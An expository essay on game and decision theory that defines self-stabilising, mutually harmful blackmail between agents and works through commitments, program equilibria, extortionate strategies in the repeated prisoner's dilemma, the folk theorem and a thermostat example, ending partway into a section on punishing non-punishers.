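# Mutually Harmful Blackmail That Sustains Itself Between Agents, and How to Rule It Out

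## Background: games, commitments and conditional policies

In mutually harmful blackmail, several agents keep one another in an outcome they all dislike, because each has committed to doing something worse to any other agent that leaves. The subject belongs to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.

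Suppose two countries have tariffs on each other's goods. The tariffs cost both of them money, and neither government wants them. But each government has irrevocably pledged to blockade the other's ports if the other lifts its tariff, so both tariffs stay. Unlike ordinary blackmail, this benefits nobody. Each government knows that both would do better without the tariffs, and a blockade would harm the country that mounted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines game theory in a way that allows for outcomes none of the agents intended, but it is still puzzling that rational agents would reach one through such threats.

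### Payoffs, dominance and equilibrium

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a function that assigns every player a payoff for each combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player, taking into account everything the player cares about.

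The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies games between computer programs, describes a version of it in Filan's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Two strangers choose at the same time whether to take $1 for themselves or give the other $3. Each gets $3 if both give, and $1 if both take. If one takes and the other gives, the taker gets $4 and the giver gets nothing.

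A *dominant action* gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the others do. Taking is dominant here because it always adds a dollar to the taker's own payoff. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. If a₁ and a₂ are the two players' choices and u₁ is the first player's payoff, the condition for the first player is u₁(a₁, a₂) ≥ u₁(b, a₂) for every other choice b. The condition for the second player is the same with the roles exchanged. Both players taking is an equilibrium, since either would drop from $1 to nothing by giving instead.

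Two takers get $1 each, while two givers get $3 each. An outcome is *Pareto-dominated* when another available outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none, and strictly so when the other outcome is better for all. Both players taking is therefore strictly Pareto-dominated by both giving. A Nash equilibrium can be strictly Pareto-dominated because its definition covers only changes that one player makes alone.

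A player's *punishment level*, or minmax value, is the lowest payoff that the other players can force on it when it replies as well as it can. For the first of two players, this is min over a₂ of max over a₁ of u₁(a₁, a₂). In the money game, the worst a stranger can do is take, and the best reply is to take as well, so the punishment level is $1.

### The harm game

The example used from here on is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Each of two players can do nothing (N), hurt the other (H) or devastate the other (D). Playing H lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and the other's by 3. Playing D lowers the player's own payoff by 2 and the other's by 10. These losses add up, so if one player plays D and the other plays H, the first loses 2 from its own action and 3 from the other's, ending at −5, while the second loses 1 and 10, ending at −11. In the table, the first number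 in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | N | H | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **N** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 | −10, −2 |
| **H** | −1, −3 | −4, −4 | −11, −5 |
| **D** | −2, −10 | −5, −11 | −12, −12 |

N is dominant. In every column, the row player gets exactly 1 more from N than from H and exactly 2 more than from D, because its own action never changes how the other player's action affects it. N,N is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. From H,H, for example, either player can stop hurting the other by switching to N and raise its own payoff from −4 to −3.

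The players rank some outcomes differently, since each would rather hurt the other than be hurt, but they agree that N,N is best. N is also each player's dominant action, so players who choose separately still reach the best outcome for the pair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the dominant actions leave both players worse off than if they had cooperated, and a great deal of theory tries to solve this problem. The harm game doesn't have this problem, because two sensible players will do nothing and each get 0 if they simply choose actions.

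The punishment level is −10. If the other player has settled on D, replying with N, H or D yields −10, −11 or −12, so the best reply yields −10. Mixing D with milder actions would only raise the victim's payoff, so the punisher can't force it lower by randomizing. Playing D lowers the punisher's own payoff by 2, so it would rather not punish. But a player at H,H gets −4, so punishment could still reduce its payoff by 6.

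Published games also contain actions like D. *Disarmament Games* (2017) adds a third action, called Painful, to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Like D, Painful is strictly dominated, and mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. Ordinary analysis eliminates such an action at the first step because no rational player would choose it for its own sake, but a player could possibly use it as a threat.

### Commitment

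The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how an action that nobody wants to take can still influence what others do. The tactics he focuses on in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) all involve voluntarily and irreversibly giving up freedom of choice. A *commitment* in this sense is a step that removes or penalises some of one's own later options, in a way the other side can see.

One of his examples is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it, so the seller won't believe the buyer if he merely says he will pay no more than $16,000. But the buyer can first make an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total. By making higher prices worse for himself, the buyer has made his refusal to pay them credible, and the seller can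 only accept $16,000 or keep the house.

Threats require the same device. Schelling distinguishes threats of acts that the threatener would have no incentive to perform, before or after the event, such as ramming a car that does not give way. The threatener benefits from being committed to the act but would lose by carrying it out. If the threat fails, it no longer serves a purpose, and both sides would then benefit from undoing the commitment. A threat to play D in the harm game is of this kind.

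An unconditional commitment to a single action often fails to deter another player. Schelling describes a game in which one player, North, would like to leave the status quo, and the other, East, can respond only with a move that hurts both. If East commits to making that move regardless of what North does, North has no reason to stay, and if East commits to abstaining, North leaves. To deter North, East has to commit to what Schelling calls "a conditional choice", making the hurtful move if North leaves the status quo and abstaining if North stays.

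Schelling also shows where the hurtful move may come from. Suppose that in one game each player secures its own result and can threaten nothing, while in a second game the players' interests coincide completely. Neither game allows extortion on its own. But if the players decide both games together, East can threaten to spoil the second unless North gives way in the first, and East loses nothing if the threat works. Schelling remarks that, from the standpoint of the first game, East might as well threaten to burn down North's house.

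### From actions to policies

When agents can make conditional commitments, it is natural to treat each agent as choosing a *policy*, a rule that fixes what it does in every situation it might meet, including how it replies to others. "I go on vacation if you go, and stay at home if you don't" is a policy. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021), the source of the vacation example, defines a conditional strategy as a function from the other players' actions to one's own. In the harm game, a conditional strategy specifies one of three actions in reply to each of N, H and D, so each player has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 conditional strategies. Three are constant, such as "N whatever happens". The other 24 include "H if the other player plays H, and D otherwise".

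The mathematician Nigel Howard built a theory on this step in the 1960s and early 1970s. In his "metagame", one player picks an ordinary action and the other picks a rule for replying to it. The construction can then go up a level, with the first player picking a rule for replying to the second player's rule. In the harm game, the second player has 27 rules, so the first has 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. More importantly, a rule at the first level responds to what the other player does, while a rule at the second level responds to how the other player would have reacted, including replies that are never made.

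Howard let the players condition in turn, one level at a time. If both condition at once, their rules may not determine a single outcome. Bastianello and Ismail give the example of two travellers, one who goes if and only if the other goes, and one who goes if and only if the other stays at home. No combination of going and staying satisfies both rules. If each traveller instead copies the other, both going and both staying are consistent, so the rules alone don't determine which happens. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* stipulates that the players receive the worst payoff in the game unless one of the combinations that satisfy the rules is at least as good for everyone as all the others. This makes the mathematics work, but it is an assumption, and others are possible.

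### Program games

Another way out is to let each policy respond to the text of the other. In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program instead of an action. Each program takes the other's source code as input and outputs an action, and the players receive the payoffs of the original game. Duclaux and colleagues write run(p‖q) for the action that program p outputs when its input is program q, so the first player's payoff from the pair (p, q) is u₁(run(p‖q), run(q‖p)). A program game is itself an ordinary game in which the actions are programs, and its Nash equilibria are called program equilibria. Players can still choose any original action by submitting a program that ignores its input and always plays that action.

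Oesterheld's standard illustration is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that gives if the other program is identical to itself and takes otherwise. If both players submit this program, both programs give and each player earns $3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program takes, and the player who switched earns at most $1. Oesterheld traces the setting to about 1984 and counts roughly three later rediscoveries; Duclaux and colleagues credit Moshe Tennenholtz, whose 2004 paper established the term, with introducing it.

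A program can base its action on features of the other program's code that have no strategic meaning. In Oesterheld's example, it checks whether the fifth character is an "a". The identity test has a related weakness, since one extra space in the other player's file makes it fail. Circularity can also return, because two programs that each begin by simulating the other may never stop. Duclaux and colleagues avoid this by allowing only programs that halt on one another.

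Software is the clearest example of a program game, but the model covers any binding procedure that outsiders can inspect, such as the company bylaws and governmental constitutions that Duclaux and colleagues mention. The policy must be fixed and visible before anybody acts. Under the same conditions, agents can also hold one another to outcomes that all of them dislike.

### Choosing a policy before learning one's situation

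Programs carry out their instructions because they have no alternative, but an agent that can reconsider needs another reason to stick to its policy. A case in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), now known to decision theorists as Parfit's hitchhiker, shows what that reason could be. A man's car breaks down at midnight in the desert. The only other driver around would take him home for a large reward, which he can pay only after they arrive. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Because he knows that paying would be worse for him once he is home, he cannot convincingly promise to pay, and he spends the night in the desert.

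Parfit argues that he cannot simply decide to keep his promise, even though he would gain a great deal by deciding so, because he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. If he can make that decision, he is not a person who never acts against his own interest.

Suppose, for illustration, that the reward is 100 and a night in the desert is as bad as losing 1,000. Judged once the stranded driver is home, paying yields −100 and not paying yields 0. Judged from before the breakdown, a policy of paying yields −100 and a policy of not paying yields −1,000, because the other driver responds to the policy. *Updateless* choice means selecting the policy that does best from the earlier standpoint and then acting on it, even after learning facts that make the prescribed action a losing one. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, later refined it so that the agent selects the entire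 policy at once, since the best response in one situation can depend on the responses in others.

Defenders of updateless choice call the driver's eventual payment rational, but Parfit did not. On his account, the self-interest theory of rationality tells the driver to become trustworthy if he can, yet still classes the payment as irrational. He supports this with the example of a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad, so that a robber's threats no longer work on him. Parfit argues that taking the drug is rational but that what the man does under its influence is not. Both sides can still agree that the driver gets home if he will predictably pay.

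*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* points out that letting its action depend on later information helps an agent respond well in some situations and exposes it to exploitation in others. Fixing more in advance is therefore not always better. In the harm game, an agent that decides afresh at each moment will never play D, because D always leaves it 2 worse off than doing nothing. An agent that chose its policy beforehand may play D despite the loss because its policy calls for it, and another agent that can see the policy has reason to take the threat seriously.

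## What counts as self-stabilising, mutually harmful blackmail

If both players in the harm game hold visible policies that call for D, they may end up hurting each other even though both would rather do nothing. "Self-stabilising, mutually harmful blackmail" describes this situation. Game theorists and decision theorists do not seem to use the full phrase as a technical term, but its ideas are standard. Three conditions are enough to define the phrase.

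### Three conditions

Take a set of policies, one for each agent, and the outcome they jointly produce. The set is mutually harmful blackmail if it meets a harm condition, a stability condition and a threat condition:

1. Harm: every agent is worse off than in the default outcome, which is what happens if no agent makes or answers a threat.
2. Stability: no agent gains by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs.
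3. Threat: every agent would gain by acting differently if the others simply went on doing what they are doing now, and only their threats take that gain away.

Let p be the set of policies, a the actions they produce, d the default outcome and a₋ᵢ the actions of everyone except agent i. For every agent i, the harm condition is uᵢ(p) < uᵢ(d). The stability condition is that p is a Nash equilibrium among policies. The threat condition is that some action b has uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(a), so a is not a Nash equilibrium among actions.

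Suppose both players in the harm game have the policy "H if the other plays H, and D otherwise", and the result is H,H. Each gets −4, which is worse than the default of 0. If one player switched to N while the other kept playing H, the first would get −3, a gain of 1. But the other's policy is to play D in response to N, so switching to N yields −10, and switching to D yields −12. This example therefore meets all three conditions.

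This blackmail can break down because either player can replace its policy with "H whatever happens" without losing anything. The player's action stays the same, so the other still plays H and both still get −4. The player gains nothing, as the stability condition requires, but the other player can now switch to N without punishment and get −3.

In a stronger form, the other agents also punish an agent for dropping its own threat. A threat triggered only by actions can't do this, because a player who drops its threat still plays H. The threat has to be *policy-conditioned*, meaning that it depends on the other agent's policy, including what that policy prescribes in situations that never arise. A program can make such a threat by playing H if the other program is identical to itself and D otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets −4. A player who replaces it with "always H"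 gets −11, and no replacement yields more than −10. A set of policies is *self-stabilising* when it punishes any agent that leaves it, including one that only drops its own threat.

### When the blackmailer profits

Ordinary blackmail can also be stable, but somebody gains from it. *The Blackmail Equation*, an online essay based on a model by the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a baron and a countess who have had an affair. Each would lose 100 if the affair were exposed. The countess can pay the baron 10 or refuse. After seeing whether she has paid, the baron can keep silent or reveal the affair. He therefore has four policies, and she chooses her best reply to whichever one he adopts.

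| Baron's policy | Countess's best reply | Payoffs (baron, countess) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep silent whatever she does | Not pay | 0, 0 |
| Reveal whatever she does | Not pay | −100, −100 |
| Reveal if she pays, keep silent if she doesn't | Not pay | 0, 0 |
| Keep silent if she pays, reveal if she doesn't | Pay | 10, −10 |

The baron does best with the last policy. The damage exposure would do to him doesn't matter, because he never has to reveal anything. According to the essay, he could just as well threaten to burn down his own palace, provided he could commit to it.

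The outcome is stable because the countess would drop from −10 to −100 if she refused to pay, and the baron cannot get more than 10. She pays only because of his threat, since she would keep her 10 if he were going to stay silent anyway. But the baron gets more than his default payoff of 0, so the harm condition fails.

Giving the countess a threat of her own would not be enough to make the blackmail mutually harmful. In an invented extension of the example, she and her blackmailer each demand 10 from the other under threat of exposure. The payments cancel out and both end at 0. If some of the money is lost in transfer, so that each pays 10 and receives 8, the blackmail becomes mutually harmful, because both end at −2 and neither dares to stop paying.

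Two threats meet the stability condition if each policy is a best reply to the other once both are in place, however the agents came to adopt them. An argument in *The Blackmail Equation* therefore doesn't rule out mutual blackmail. In it, the baron works out how the countess would respond to each of his possible policies, while she treats his policy as a fixed fact that she can't influence. Yudkowsky calls this a superior epistemic vantage. Two agents cannot both have it over each other, because each would have to be right that the other takes its policy as given. *The Blackmail Equation* describes the argument as simplified, but even the full version would only show that two agents cannot both arrive at their threats by the baron's method.

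### Bad outcomes without threats, and threats without stability

Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is stable and bad for both players, but it needs no threat. Defecting is the dominant action, as McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues note in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (2025), so a player who stops defecting while the other continues does worse, and the threat condition fails. In the harm game, a player who left H,H would gain 1 if nobody punished the move. Removing the ability to make conditional commitments would therefore return both players at H,H to doing nothing, but it would not stop two defectors in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma from defecting.

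The game of chicken involves threats, but its result is not stable. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. A driver who visibly locks the steering wheel first wins, because the other then does better to swerve. If both lock their wheels before either sees the other do it, they crash.

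The crash is worse for both drivers than the default of swerving. But against a driver who is certain to go straight, a policy of swerving yields −1 instead of −10, so each driver would have done better by choosing it. Their commitments are therefore not best replies to each other, even though locking the wheels makes them irrevocable.

The same conflict can arise between the baron and the countess. If he has committed to revealing the affair unless she pays, and she has committed never to pay a blackmailer, both get −100. She would have got −10 by paying, and he would have got 0 by making no threat. Commenters on *The Blackmail Equation* disagreed about who should prevail. One argued that whoever commits first wins, since a later commitment by the countess can't change what the baron is already bound to do. Another replied that "first" means nothing for agents whose source code fixes their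 behaviour from the start, and that such code may include a commitment to ignore other agents' commitments. Either way, if both agents do refuse to yield, each would have done better with another policy.

A discussion of *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, an essay by the decision theorist Vladimir Nesov, comes close to describing mutual blackmail. One commenter mentions a firefighters' strike in which the union and city hall accuse each other of endangering the public. Another compares the strike to the game of chicken and remarks that when neither side gives way, "everyone is, in fact, being blackmailed". That description captures the harm and pressure on both sides. But if the strike has the payoffs of chicken, either side would then gain by giving way, so the stability condition fails.

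### Two extortioners

A more difficult case comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet round after round and each cares about its long-run average payoff. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, use the conventional payoffs. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the player it exploits gets 0. They showed that one player, X, can choose a strategy that enforces

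s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1)

whatever the other player, Y, does. Here s_X and s_Y are the two average scores, and χ is the *extortion factor*. If χ is 3, X's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is always three times Y's.

X needs to remember only the previous round. Its strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives an elementary proof that this is enough. X chooses the probabilities so that, in every round, the expected value of (X's payoff − 1) − χ(Y's payoff − 1) is proportional to the change in X's probability of cooperating from that round to the next. Because a probability stays between 0 and 1, its average change per round goes to zero over many rounds, and so does the average of the expression.

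If both players use such a strategy with a factor of 3, their gains over 1, g_X and g_Y, must satisfy g_X = 3g_Y and g_Y = 3g_X. Then g_X = 9g_X, so both gains must be zero. Each player gets 1, though both could have 3. This looks like mutually harmful blackmail, since each player seems to keep the other's payoff low by insisting on an unfair share.

To check for stability, suppose that Y gives up its own extortion and always cooperates. Press and Dyson's example of a strategy with factor 3 cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation and 7/26 after a round in which X exploited Y. The other two probabilities no longer matter, because Y never defects. If v is the long-run share of rounds in which both cooperate, then

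v = (11/13)v + (7/26)(1 − v), so v = 7/11.

In the remaining 4/11 of rounds, X defects against a cooperating Y. Y's average is (7/11) × 3 + (4/11) × 0 = 21/11, or about 1.91. X's average is (7/11) × 3 + (4/11) × 5 = 41/11, or about 3.73. Y gains 10/11 over 1 and X gains 30/11, which is the required ratio of one to three. Both scores match those Press and Dyson report.

Yielding raises Y's score from 1 to 1.91, so two extortionate strategies are not in equilibrium. By Press and Dyson's general formula, the gain from yielding is 10/(2 + 3χ), which shrinks as the extortion factor χ grows but is positive for every finite χ. Y can also move to full cooperation gradually. Chen and Zinger (2014), in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, proved that if Y keeps making small changes that raise its own score, every such path leads to the highest scores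 that X's strategy allows.

Y may still have a reason to refuse. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Shulman 2012) explains that a player who understands the extortion can always defect, which lowers both players' payoffs, in the hope that the extortioner will settle for a fairer split. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. Refusal makes sense only if the extortioner might change its strategy. If it never will, Y simply loses by refusing, just as a driver loses by going straight at another driver whose wheel is locked.

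Extortion fares no better in large populations. Hilbe and colleagues compared an extortioner with four well-known strategies, including always cooperating and always defecting, and found that no Nash equilibrium involved the extortioner. *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (2014) makes the same observation: "If everybody extorts, it is better to cooperate." But Hilbe and colleagues found that extortioners persist in very small populations, where a strategy spreads by outscoring its rivals even if its own score is low. Yielding to an extortion factor of 3 raises a player's own score by about 0.91 and the extortioner's by about 2.73. A player who cared mainly about the gap between the scores would not yield, but its payoffs would no longer be those of the prisoner's dilemma.

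The repeated prisoner's dilemma also limits how much harm an extortioner can do. Y can always secure at least 1 by defecting, so X can withhold the benefits of cooperation but can't push Y below the mutual defection payoff. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) considers repeated games in which some outcomes leave both players below what each could guarantee itself. In these games, the victim can drive its own score below the reference level, and the extortioner's score then falls further. With a factor of 3, a victim who scores 1 below that level leaves the extortioner 3 below it, so the extortioner is open to extortion too. D,D is such an outcome in the harm game, since it yields −12 for each player and either can guarantee itself −10 by playing N.

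### Does a threat need a baseline?

The harm condition compares an outcome with the default, but it is not obvious what the default is. Nesov starts from the usual picture, in which doing nothing is the default, harming someone leaves them worse off than the default, and helping them leaves them better off. A blackmailer offers the victim two options that are both worse for them than the default, whereas the options offered in ordinary bargaining are better for the other party.

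Nesov doubts that this distinction is part of the decision problem itself. Once someone has made a threat or an offer, the default is no longer possible, so Nesov questions why it should affect the choice. Without a default for comparison, refraining from harm looks the same as doing good, and a bomber could call leaving your car intact a charitable gift. Nesov hypothesises that "blackmail" is just how it feels to have an intuition against cooperating without knowing the reasons behind it. If so, anyone following the advice not to respond to blackmail would still have to rely on intuition for the difficult part, deciding which cases are blackmail.

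*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on preventing threats, supports part of this. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's $10,000 and costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. Any payment between nothing and $10,000 leaves both better off than if she pressed the button. Their negotiation has the same structure as a buyer and a seller bargaining over gains from trade.

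Commenters on Nesov's essay proposed several ways to identify the default. One suggested a Schelling point, the outcome people expect without discussing it. People usually expect strangers to leave each other alone, but they expect a bystander to rescue a drowning child. If the bystander demands $1,000 to pull the child out, the demand seems like blackmail even though he threatens only to do nothing. This approach fits ordinary usage well, but it relies on shared expectations, which a table of payoffs doesn't contain. According to another reply in the thread, the concept of a Schelling point is itself far from formally understood.

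A second proposal was to ask what the other party would do if it believed you couldn't respond to incentives. By this test, someone who asks for money to rescue the child is blackmailing you if they would have rescued the child anyway, but offering a trade if they have no interest in children. The commenter who proposed this noticed that it would give agents a reason to make themselves crueller, so that their threats would count as offers. Nesov objected that it is unclear which of your actions would count as not responding.

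A simpler test is to treat the option that takes less effort as the default. Blowing up a car takes effort, so leaving it alone is the default. Schelling makes a related point in a passage quoted in *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”*. A driver who has parked across your road only has to stay there and let you decide whether to collide, whereas you would have to act to carry out a threat to ram him. But one commenter pointed out that a man who enjoys blowing up cars is still blackmailing you when he demands $10,000 to refrain, even though he would rather carry out the threat.

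The most promising reply is to distinguish trade from blackmail by what each side wants the other to do beforehand, rather than by finding a neutral action. People want traders to approach them, but want blackmailers to pick someone else. If you are known to pay, blackmailers have a reason to find more secrets, while traders have a reason to stock more of what you need. This is why a policy of refusing blackmail could benefit an agent, unlike a policy of refusing trade. Nesov answered that being left alone is just as counterfactual as any other event that didn't happen, so a theory still has to explain why it should count. That is fair, but a theory in which agents choose whole policies in advance can provide much of the explanation, because from that standpoint the agent has not yet been threatened and could still be left alone.

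The choice of baseline affects how to classify the extortioners. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the default could be defined as what an agent would have done if it were just maximising its own utility, though it admits that this notion is vague. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, that means defecting. A player who yields to an extortion factor of 3 gets 1.91 instead of 1, so by this standard the extortioner is only driving a hard bargain. If the default is mutual cooperation, the same player has lost more than 1, and "extortion" is accurate.

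If the harm condition required only that some available outcome be better for everyone, it would not depend on a default, meaning what the players would otherwise have done, but it would include too much. Suppose two players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma alternate between rounds of mutual cooperation and rounds of mutual defection, and each will defect forever if the other departs from the schedule. They average 2 each. A player who always defected would average 3 if the other kept to the schedule, but the threat reduces this to 1. The threats keep this arrangement stable, and both players could have had 3 by always cooperating, so it would count as mutually harmful. Yet if they would otherwise have defected in every round, the threats have raised both scores from 1 to 2. It would be odd to call that harmful, which is a reason to keep the default in the definition even though it is vague.

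In the harm game, the proposed baselines coincide. Doing nothing doesn't reduce a player's payoff, and because it is the dominant action, a player would also choose it against an opponent who can't respond or when maximising only its own payoff. N,N is also the best outcome for both players, so H,H is harmful compared with both the default and the best available alternative.

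## How threats hold a harmful outcome in place

A threat keeps an agent where it is by making it worse to leave than to stay. In the harm game, for example, a player at H,H could gain 1 by leaving but ends up 6 worse off if the other player responds with D. Threats can also trap a large group whose members can each do only a little harm.

### The thermostat example

Jessica Taylor, a researcher who has worked on decision theory, devised an example with a hundred players. In every ten-second round, each player sets a dial between 30 and 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the hundred dials, and each player's payoff is minus that temperature. The players cannot die or leave, and the rounds go on forever.

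Turning a dial down by one degree cools the room by a hundredth of a degree, whatever the other players do. The dominant setting is therefore 30, and everyone is most comfortable if all players choose it. As in the harm game, players who simply choose actions reach the best outcome.

Now suppose all the players follow the same rule. The required setting is 99 in the first round. If anyone sets a dial below the required setting, the required setting for the next round is 100, and otherwise it is 99. Everybody always chooses the required setting, so the temperature stays at 99 degrees.

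A player who turns its dial down to 30 for one round lowers the average by 69/100, or 0.69 degrees, to 98.31. In the next round, all the dials are at 100, which makes the room 1 degree hotter than it would have been. The temperatures over the two rounds add up to 198.31 instead of 198, so turning the dial down leaves the player 0.31 degrees worse off in total.

Staying at 30 doesn't help either. The other 99 players then choose 100 in every round, and the temperature is (99 × 100 + 30)/100 = 99.3 degrees. The player gains 0.69 degrees once, loses 0.3 in every later round, and is worse off overall by the fourth round. The harshest punishment the others can impose is to choose 100, and the player's best response is to choose 30, so the punishment level is 99.3 degrees. Threats could never hold the room at 99.5, because any player could get 99.3 or lower by always choosing 30.

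A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no player gains by deviating alone. Here, two players could escape together. If both stay at 30 while the other 98 punish them, the temperature is 98.6 degrees, cooler than the usual setting. If the usual setting were 98, it would take three players, since the temperature would be 98.6 with two and 97.9 with three.

*Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, a short essay on the example, points out that even one stubborn player could end the arrangement. If that player stays at 30 forever, the required setting stays at 100 forever, so each of the others can turn down its own dial without making the next round any hotter.

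The essay proposes a graded punishment that would be harder to exhaust. To withstand ten stubborn players, the required setting starts at 89 and rises by one for each player who disobeyed in the previous round, up to a maximum of 100. Ten players who stay at 30 push it to 99, which leaves one more degree for punishing an eleventh. This works for up to about 30 stubborn players, because when only 70 others still obey, turning their dials up one degree warms the room by 0.7 degrees, exactly as much as one player cools it by turning down from 100 to 30.

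The graded version is more robust because it is less harmful. At 99 degrees, the players are only 0.3 degrees better off than at the punishment level, so a threat can't make them much worse off. In the harm game, H,H is 6 better than the punishment level, so a threat can be far more effective.

### The folk theorem for repeated games

The thermostat example is an instance of a general result called the folk theorem. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007), a paper on cooperation in games played only once, gives a standard statement of the theorem. When patient players repeat a game, their possible equilibrium payoffs are exactly the feasible payoffs that give every player at least its punishment level. Payoffs are *feasible* if some mixture of the game's outcomes produces them on average. The paper credits early versions of the theorem to Aumann and Shapley (1976) and Rubinstein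 (1979), and later ones to Fudenberg and Maskin (1986). According to *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, an online introduction to Taylor's example, game theorists already knew the result in the 1950s but did not write it up until the 1970s.

The easy part of the proof is that no equilibrium can give a player less than its punishment level, because the player could instead play its best reply to the others in every round.

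Every feasible set of payoffs at or above the punishment levels can be sustained. The players follow a schedule of actions that produces those payoffs on average. If one player departs from it, all the others switch permanently to the actions that hold that player to its punishment level. The player may gain in the round in which it departs, but afterwards it gets at most its punishment level. If players care about their average payoff over an endless future, a gain in one round doesn't change that average, so departing can't leave a player better off.

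The theorem doesn't require players to be infinitely patient. Suppose that each round counts δ times as much as the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1. Let G be a player's gain from departing for one round, x its payoff in each round if it stays, and v its punishment level. By departing, the player gains G immediately and loses x − v in every later round. It has no reason to depart if

G ≤ (x − v) × δ/(1 − δ).

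At H,H in the harm game, G is 1 and x − v is 6, so the condition holds whenever δ is at least 1/7. In the thermostat example, G is 0.69 and x − v is 0.3, so δ has to be at least about 0.70. A severe punishment can therefore restrain players who care very little about the future.

If the harm game is repeated, players can also get stuck in outcomes much worse than H,H. Suppose they devastate each other in two rounds out of three and do nothing in the third. They average −8 each, which is above −10, so sufficiently patient players could hold each other to this schedule.

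All these outcomes depend on the option to devastate (D). If the players could only do nothing (N) or hurt each other (H), the harshest punishment would be H. The best reply to H is N, which yields −3, so the punishment level would be −3 instead of −10. No threat could then sustain H,H, because it yields −4, which is worse than −3. Having D available makes H,H stable even if nobody ever plays D, while N,N is stable without any punishment.

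The folk theorem shows that cooperation can last in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two strangers who play the money game repeatedly can each give $3 until the other takes, and then take forever. Mutual giving pays each player $3 a round and the punishment level is $1, so patient players have no reason to take. But the theorem also shows that a room can stay at 99 degrees, and it gives no reason to expect one outcome more than the other.

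Cooperation in the dilemma is also less robust than harm in the harm game. *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* describes how cooperation unravels if the players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds. Nobody can punish what a player does in the tenth round, so both players take. Since both will take in the tenth round regardless, taking in the ninth can't be punished either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

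Harm doesn't unravel in this way. In a ten-round harm game, both players must do nothing in the last round, but in the ninth they can still threaten to play D in the tenth. A player who left H,H in the ninth round would gain 1 and then lose 10. The threat works because the last round would otherwise pay 0, well above the punishment level, whereas two takers in the dilemma are already at their punishment level and can't be punished further. It does assume that a player would carry out a costly threat when no rounds remain, which raises the question of whether the threat is credible.

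### Programs that compare texts

Players of a repeated game can punish a departure only after it has happened. A program that reads the other players' programs can detect a departure before anyone acts, so it can punish one even in a game played once. Tennenholtz (2004) used this in *Program Equilibrium* to prove a counterpart of the folk theorem: the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible payoffs that give every player at least its punishment level.

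The proof constructs one program for all the players to submit. The program lists each player's target action and what the other players must do to hold that player to its punishment level. When it runs on behalf of one player, it compares the text of every other player's program with its own. If all the texts are the same, it plays that player's target action. If it finds a different text, it plays that player's part in punishing whoever submitted the different text.

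When everybody submits this program, everybody gets the target payoff. Anyone who submits a different program immediately triggers the punishment and gets at most the punishment level, which is no better than the target. The program compares the texts character by character, so it doesn't need to predict what another program would do. It also contains no loops, so it always halts. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs that simulate each other can't achieve all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem without a shared source of randomness.

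For H,H in the harm game, this construction gives the program described earlier: "if your text equals mine, hurt; otherwise devastate". If both players submit it, each gets −4, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most −10. No player can get less than −10 in equilibrium, because "always do nothing" guarantees at least −10.

A thermostat player who deviates gets one cooler round before the punishment begins, so whether it deviates depends on how patient it is. In the program game, the punishment comes without that delay. A player never gains by switching programs, so even one who cared nothing about the future would keep its program.

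Programs can also sustain outcomes worse than H,H. Tennenholtz allows each program to randomise independently. If two matching programs each play D with probability 1/2 and H otherwise, each player's expected payoff is −8, which is still better than −10.

Because the comparison treats all differences alike, an agent cannot show good will by submitting a slightly gentler version.

### Punishing those who fail to punish

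Punishing someone usually harms the punisher too. A player who uses D loses 2, so in a large group everyone would rather leave the punishing to somebody else. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe this as a new problem that arises when punishment is used to explain cooperation. People who punish defectors provide a public good, and those who cooperate but never punish can exploit them. If everyone relies on others to punish, nobody does, and the threat disappears.

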